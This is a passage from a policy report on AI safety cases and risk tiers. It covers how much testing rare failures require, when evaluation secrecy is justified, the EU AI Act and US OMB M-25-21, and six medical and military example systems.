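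Insiders also need someone to challenge them, and QinetiQ's role shows that appointing an independent adviser is not enough. For the discharge tool, ward doctors and pharmacists should write the safety case, and a reviewer from outside the hospital should look for flaws in it. The reviewer would need access to real drafts and the power to delay the launch. Under JSP 936, large projects and those with significant ethical risk "should" have independent ethics assurance, which is only a recommendation. The ministry could reasonably make this assurance compulsory for anything rated critical or severe.

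Competent reviewers may still disagree about whether a safety case is adequate. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which covers discussions about certifying AI in machinery, reports difficulty in setting objective criteria that would lead different auditors to the same verdict. Auditors also need expertise in both safety and data science. One way to check reviewers would be to plant ten flaws in a copy of the case. If a reviewer finds only two, their approval of the real case is weak evidence that it is sound.

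Safety engineers call a recorded doubt a defeater because it could defeat a claim. *Defeater Cards* (2026) is about describing and managing these doubts, and cites earlier work that used language models to find them. In the discharge case, the most important defeater is that doctors may overlook omissions. The record should state what evidence would settle the doubt and who must obtain it.

Writing down a doubt achieves little if nobody has to act on it. The ministry accepted the Nimrod's safety case despite its unresolved risks. Richard and colleagues propose giving each doubt that testing cannot settle a named owner and an expiry condition. For example, the hospital's medical director might accept the doubt about omissions for three months or 5,000 summaries, whichever comes first. After that, staff would have to stop using the tool unless the director had reviewed new evidence and renewed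 the approval.

Expiry conditions are especially useful for AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps and may choose their own tools and sources. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight underlying assumptions that are less likely to hold for agents. One is that the system in use is the same as the one testers examined, but an agent that remembers past work can change from week to week without a software update. Richard and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot support broad claims about agents. As the methods mature, they may support narrower claims, such as those about an agent confined to a fixed mission with hard limits on its actions.

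An organisation can revise a safety case without redoing all of it. If the vendor updates the discharge tool's model, the hospital must reassess the claims about drafting errors and doctors' checks, but its audit of patient records remains valid. Pharmacists would still need 250 hours to check another 1,500 drafts at ten minutes each. The hospital might therefore prefer to keep the old version for several months, if the vendor agrees to support it.

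The supplier's contract is part of the safety case. JSP 936 requires teams to monitor an AI's performance and to have procedures for assuring it after changes, but CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* reports that this duty has not yet been turned into specific contract terms. Without a term requiring notice of updates, a supplier could change a model without telling the Ministry of Defence, whose safety case would then cover software it no longer uses.

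## How risk tiers bear on public evaluation and private deployment

A safety case covers one use of a system, and the risk tier of that use should determine how strong the case must be. A higher tier should mean more evidence, more independent assessors and tighter limits on early use. Whether to keep the evaluation secret is a separate decision that depends on whether publication would expose patients, reveal capabilities to an enemy or spoil the test. Publishing the evaluation of a very dangerous system may cause none of these problems.

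### What should rise with the tier

Higher risk tiers should require more evidence because a mistaken decision to deploy does more harm. A few hundred test cases may be enough for software that schedules appointments, since a double booking is a minor inconvenience that staff can fix. A hospital would learn little about an insulin app from the same number of cases, which could miss rare but potentially fatal errors.

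Independent evaluation matters most when errors are harmful and hard to see. A clinic will quickly notice a bad scheduling tool, no matter who tested it. The first version of Epic's sepsis alert missed most cases at Michigan, and hospitals did not notice until outside researchers counted them. In Utah, the doctors who judged Doctronic's prescription renewals worked for the company. That is tolerable while they check every prescription, but their judgments are weak support for letting the AI act alone.

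AI systems in higher risk tiers should have more limited early use, because testers will always miss some faults. Mass General Brigham first ran its sepsis alert in a shadow deployment, and Utah began with 250 patients and a doctor's check.

Limiting a deployment protects people only if it limits how many people an error could hurt. Maven's classified network restricts only who can log in. For a targeting aid, the relevant limit is on the number and type of strikes it may influence.

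### The arithmetic of rare failures

The failure rate a risk tier allows determines how many trials a test needs. If a system fails at a rate *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Review time at ten minutes each |
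|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 5,000 hours, or two and a half years for one person |

The larger test also has to finish without a failure. A single failure in 30,000 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/*n*, or 1 in 10,000, to about 4.7/*n*, or roughly 1 in 6,300.

The rule also shows how restricting a tool's use can make up for limited evidence. After *n* trials without a failure, the next *m* uses should produce at most about 3*m*/*n* failures on average, if they resemble the trials. After 300 such trials, a tool could handle 100 cases before this upper estimate reached one failure.

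The risk tier sets the acceptable number of expected failures over a deployment. One expected failure might be acceptable for a tool that drafts clinic letters, since a doctor reads them. For an insulin app that sets doses without a check, the limit might be 0.01 expected dangerous doses in total. At that limit, even 30,000 clean trials would justify only 100 doses. The app's maker would need another safeguard, such as a hard cap on the dose or a clinician who approves each one. Every dose a clinician checks also adds to the evidence.

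Test cases are rarely independent. Ramaswamy and colleagues ran 64 emergency tests on ChatGPT Health, but these were 16 versions of each of four cases. Suppose a developer rewords 60 scenarios 500 times each and reports 30,000 trials without a failure. If the model treats every version of a scenario alike, those trials provide only as much evidence as 60 would, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 10,000.

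Partial similarity between versions of a scenario also greatly reduces the effective number of trials. Statisticians often estimate that number as *n* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*], where *n* is the total number of trials, *k* is the number of versions of each scenario and *r* is the correlation between their results. With 500 versions and a correlation of only 0.1, the 30,000 trials are equivalent to about 590 independent ones, and the bound is about 1 in 200.

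Test cases may also differ from real ones. Suppose an AI medical adviser gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 100,000 English conversations and 1 of every 50 Spanish ones, and a tenth of its users talk to it in Spanish. Its overall rate is about 1 in 500, but a test of 30,000 English conversations would probably contain no dangerous advice.

In war, opponents look for cases where a system fails. A munition that misidentifies one scene in 10,000 could fail far more often against an enemy who has found that scene and can reproduce it with plywood and paint. The 3/*n* rule is therefore more useful for identifying tests that are too small than for establishing that a system is safe.

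Monitoring after release could provide the missing trials under real conditions, but few makers appear to plan it well. *The Open-Box Fallacy*, an anonymous 2026 position paper on when to authorize AI, cites a review of documents for FDA-approved AI devices, which found that only 9% of the documents contained a prospective study of the device after sale.

### What should decide secrecy

Each good reason for secrecy applies to particular information, so it rarely justifies withholding a whole evaluation.

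| Reason for secrecy | What to withhold | What testers can still publish | When to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication would expose patients | Records and conversations | Methods, error rates and number of patients | When patients consent or researchers can reliably anonymize the data |
| It would help an enemy | Weaknesses, sensor limits and the countermeasures tested | Intended use, number of trials and whether the system met a set standard | When engineers have fixed the weakness or the military has retired the system |
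| It would spoil the test | Questions and answers | Scores and the scoring method | When testers retire the questions |

*The Open-Box Fallacy* proposes a similar division, in which scoring rules and lists of failure types are open but access to private data and sensitive tests is restricted. Companies often also cite commercial confidentiality as a reason to restrict access. That can justify withholding a model's code, but it is a poor reason to hide how often a hospital alert misses sepsis.

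In the cases examined here, secrecy depended more on who held the results than on how dangerous the system was. The Pentagon would not name the models in its medical chatbot pilot, although the names would have revealed no military capability, and Epic showed its accuracy figures only to customers. But Utah published the full list of drugs that an AI might eventually renew on its own.

### Where risk and secrecy diverge

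A high risk tier does not require a secret evaluation. Missed sepsis cases can be fatal, so a hospital needs strong evidence, outside assessors and a silent trial before it launches a sepsis alert. The Michigan researchers published the finding that one alert caught 33% of cases at one hospital, but not the patients' records, which must stay private. That finding helps other hospitals a great deal and gives no advantage to an enemy.

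A packing assistant on a classified network can be low-risk even though its tests on real data must stay secret. Suppose it works out how many boots and tents a brigade needs, and a supply officer checks each order. A mistake usually means a late delivery, but the orders could reveal where the brigade is going and when. If officials treated secrecy as a sign of high risk, senior reviewers would spend their time on a low-risk tool. The assistant's risk tier should rise only if its job changes, for example if it starts deciding how much blood a field hospital receives.

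High risk and the need for secrecy often coincide. A munition's blind spots are both deadly and useful to an enemy, and publishing a detailed test of a model's nuclear knowledge could itself be dangerous. But the reasons for treating a system as high-risk are separate from the reasons for keeping its test results secret, and one can end before the other. Once an army retires a sensor, it may be able to publish the old test results, even though a new munition with a better sensor is just as lethal.

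Secrecy should still affect one of the tier's requirements. A secret evaluation needs more independent assessors than an open evaluation of an equally risky system, because it doesn't get the checking that rivals, researchers and dissatisfied users give an open one.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, classifies an AI medical device as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. The same applies to an AI safety component of such a device. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text.

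The Act requires makers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout each system's life and to design it so that people can oversee and stop it. Makers must also test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose, but the Act sets no general number for those thresholds. A maker that chose a limit of one dangerous output in 10,000 would need at least 30,000 trials with no dangerous outputs to show that its system met the limit.

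Most of the resulting evidence goes to regulators, outside assessors and buyers. The maker must give regulators and assessors technical documentation and state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. The high-risk tier thus requires more evidence but does not require the maker to publish the tests.

The Act's criteria for adding new high-risk uses also mostly support treating risk and the need for secrecy as separate questions. They include how independently a system acts, whether people can override it or opt out, and whether its effects are reversible. None concerns whether publishing a test would help an enemy or spoil the test. One criterion, the sensitivity of the personal data involved, does overlap with a reason for secrecy, but it would justify protecting the data rather than withholding the system's error rate.

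These duties do not apply to medical devices yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to August 2, 2028, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply to the Act's separate list of high-risk uses from December 2, 2027. The amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt.

Products already on sale when the duties begin get a further exemption. If a company lawfully sells the first unit of a sepsis alert in July 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Existing device law still applies, but the exemption gives companies a reason to delay major improvements.

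The amendment also makes it easier to test medical AI in real conditions before it is sold, subject to safeguards and other European or national law. This could support the confined early use that a high risk tier calls for, as long as regulators limit the number of patients and require someone to check the results.

Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) opposed an attempt during the negotiations to move medical devices to a part of the Act where most of its requirements don't apply directly. The campaign group warned that the devices would still be called high-risk but would not be subject to meaningful high-risk duties. Lawmakers eventually moved only machinery.

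A separate proposal to revise device law would make the same shift for medical devices, although the European Commission could later restore some requirements, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. Companies argue that overlapping rules raise costs and delay useful products. That is a fair reason to combine the paperwork, but a weaker reason to drop requirements before their replacements exist.

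The European Parliament's health committee has approved a version of the MDR and IVDR revisions that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on November 25 that the full Parliament would vote in December.

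The EU AI Act excludes AI that companies sell, or governments use, exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. This exclusion reflects the limits of the EU's authority and does not mean that military AI is low-risk. For example, software that decides which wounded patients need surgery first could be high-risk under the Act when sold to civilian hospitals. A version sold only for military use would be outside the Act, even though the same error could kill a patient in either setting.

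### The American budget office's "high-impact" tier

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. Its memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), has one demanding tier, called "high-impact." AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as civil rights, health or safety.

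OMB's memorandum presumes that some AI uses are high-impact, including the medical functions of devices, patient diagnosis and treatment, and attacks that could seriously injure people. A sepsis alert in a veterans' hospital would therefore start in the high-impact tier. The memorandum allows this classification even when a human oversees the decision, which is wiser than lowering the tier on the assumption that a doctor will catch the errors.

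Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it under realistic conditions and assess its likely effects. Someone within the agency who did not help develop the system must review that assessment, and a named person must sign to accept the risk. Afterwards, the agency must monitor the system, train its operators and give affected people a way to appeal where appropriate.

An internal reviewer is better than none, but may still report to the official who wants the system. The testing rule also lets an agency without access to the model send its test data to the vendor and receive the results. Because the vendor then sees the questions and runs the test itself, an agency should use this option only if it has fresh questions in reserve.

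OMB exempts pilots from its minimum practices if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, their scale and duration are limited, and the agency follows the practices where practicable. People should be able to opt out when possible, though an unconscious patient cannot. The exemption allows agencies to test AI on less evidence because the pilots are limited, but OMB gives no number for "limited," so an agency could claim the exemption for a pilot with 50 patients or one with 5,000.

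The memorandum requires agencies to publish summaries of waivers, and of decisions that a use presumed to be high-impact is not, as far as law and government policy allow. Its minimum practices do not include publishing test results, so a veterans' hospital could fully comply without telling other hospitals how often its alert was wrong.

The definition also covers significant effects on classified information. This criterion concerns what an error could damage, so it is consistent with separating risk from secrecy. If an AI decides who may open secret files, a mistake could give a spy access, so the system needs strong evidence that it works. The agency might still be able to publish the system's false alarm rate.

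The memorandum does not cover AI that is part of a national security system, a legal category that includes many military command, intelligence and classified systems. This exception also concerns OMB's authority. In the previous version, OMB (2024) explained that the executive order behind its guidance had excluded these systems, but that their risks still needed appropriate management. The current version refers agencies to other policies, including the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

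A system's secrecy can therefore determine which rules apply to it, but should not determine how much evidence it needs. The boot planner and a program that proposes targets would probably both fall outside M-25-21, even though errors in targeting can do far more harm. The policies that govern such systems in its place need their own risk tiers.

### Six systems compared

The table applies the argument to six systems. Entries marked "law" or "policy" reflect binding rules, some of which take effect later. Unmarked entries are inferences from the cases, and no rule described here requires them.

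| System | Tier | Public evidence | Private evidence | First permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note summarizer for hospital doctors | Medium | Rate of dangerous omissions for each version | Safety case and hazard log (law in England); tests on the hospital's own records | One ward, with a doctor signing every note |
| Patient-facing insulin adviser | High (EU law from August 2028) | A trial with ordinary patients and a comparison group | Technical file for assessors (EU law from August 2028); withheld test questions | A few hundred patients, with clinicians checking each dose first |
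| Sepsis alert | High (presumed by US policy in federal hospitals) | Missed cases and false alarms at several hospitals | Testing before launch (US policy in federal hospitals); validation on local records | Shadow deployment |
| Supply planner on a classified network | Low for boots, higher for blood or ammunition | Its purpose and whether it met a set standard | Tests on classified stock and movement records | One unit, with an officer approving each order |
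| Target nomination | Very high | Number of trials, whether it met a set standard, and findings on civilian harm | Share of wrong targets for the whole system, including its databases | Shadow deployment, then a few fixed sites with recent images |
| Autonomous munition for attack | Very high; two senior reviews (US policy) | Yearly counts of approvals, refusals and waivers | Realistic tests that include enemy action (US policy) | Military equipment only, in tested terrain away from civilians |

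The sepsis alert and the target nomination system need to be introduced with similar caution, but the alert's makers and users can publish far more about it. The supply planner is much less dangerous than the alert, yet it can have less public evidence.

The target nomination row has no marked entry because M-25-21 and the weapons directive generally do not cover target nomination software, and because neither the law of war nor Memorandum 11 requires a specific number of clean trials or limits first use.

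As in Utah's phases, the first uses in the table should expand only as evidence accumulates.

### Models that move between tiers

Risk tiers work better for single-purpose products than for general-purpose models, which can do thousands of jobs. Tobey and colleagues point out that the AI Act treated general chatbots as an example of limited-risk AI, but people then used them as therapists. Similarly, staff at a military headquarters who receive an assistant for travel orders might start asking it to compare targets.

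*The Open-Box Fallacy* recommends approving a particular use by a named organization instead of approving a model in general. It cites an experiment in which AI helped consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve a harder one correctly. Similarly, a model's good results on travel orders would be poor evidence of how well it would perform on targeting.

The organization then has to check that people keep to the approved use. Suppose reviewers sample 500 of the 20,000 requests that the headquarters assistant receives in a week, and ten concern targets. Staff probably made about 400 such requests in the whole week. The headquarters should either block such requests or test the assistant for targeting and apply the higher tier. M-25-21 similarly treats a major change of purpose as a significant modification that requires reassessment.

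This works much less well for a chatbot on the open internet, where no hospital or headquarters is responsible for each use. The maker is the obvious candidate to take that responsibility, because it can see what people ask. However, the AI Act's duty to plan for foreseeable misuse applies only to systems already in the high-risk tier, so the maker of a general chatbot can avoid it because the chatbot starts in a lower tier.

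### Makers who choose the label

A company can sometimes avoid a stricter risk tier by describing its product differently. Tobey and colleagues suggest that some makers of mental health chatbots avoid FDA review by calling them wellness products. The Pentagon's weapons directive creates a similar incentive, because the Army could avoid a stricter tier by fielding a munition as semi-autonomous with its more autonomous mode switched off.

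European law also gives makers considerable influence over their systems' risk tiers. The AI Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the maker states, including in sales material. For the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, a maker can decide that its own system poses no significant risk if it documents the decision and registers the system.

The Act limits this power by counting an AI component as a safety component if its failure would endanger health or safety, even if the maker presents it as a convenience. Regulators should apply the same principle more widely and classify systems by what they can do and how people use them. If 120 of 1,000 sampled conversations with a "wellness" chatbot were about changing psychiatric medicines, that label would be hard to defend.

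Someone without a stake in the product should also be able to overrule the label. Under M-25-21, an agency official who wants to take a presumed high-impact use out of the tier must explain why in writing, and the chief AI officer can reverse the decision. But that officer is also supposed to promote the agency's use of AI and can grant waivers. An inspector outside the AI program would be a better check on that conflict than the published summaries, though the summaries are useful.

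Publishing the reason for a label rarely reveals anything sensitive. The Army could explain that a munition is semi-autonomous because a soldier selects every target, without describing its sensor. If the munition also had a mode in which it selected targets itself, that explanation would be false, and an auditor could catch it.

### Failures hidden by secrecy

The most serious objection is that officials and companies will misuse any permission to keep secrets. A tester can say that publication would help an enemy when the real reason is an embarrassing result, and outsiders cannot tell. Epic's sepsis alert and the Pentagon's medical chatbot pilot give grounds for this worry.

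Full publication would solve that problem, but its drawbacks would be too great for some systems. Brundage and colleagues argue that it would not be enough, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want auditors to choose their own measures instead of only checking the ones a company prefers. They also want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true, for example when the developer changes the model.

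When a test is secret, the agency should record what it is withholding, which of the three reasons applies, and when that reason will no longer apply. Someone outside the program should be able to reject the explanation. For example, if an agency withheld a munition's results because of a flaw in the munition's sensor, it would have to publish a summary or give a new reason once engineers had fixed the flaw.

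The shortage of qualified auditors should delay wider use, particularly for high-tier systems. If no independent person has examined a secret result, officials should treat it as missing evidence. A target nomination system whose results no independent person has examined should remain in shadow deployment, even if its developers are sure it works.
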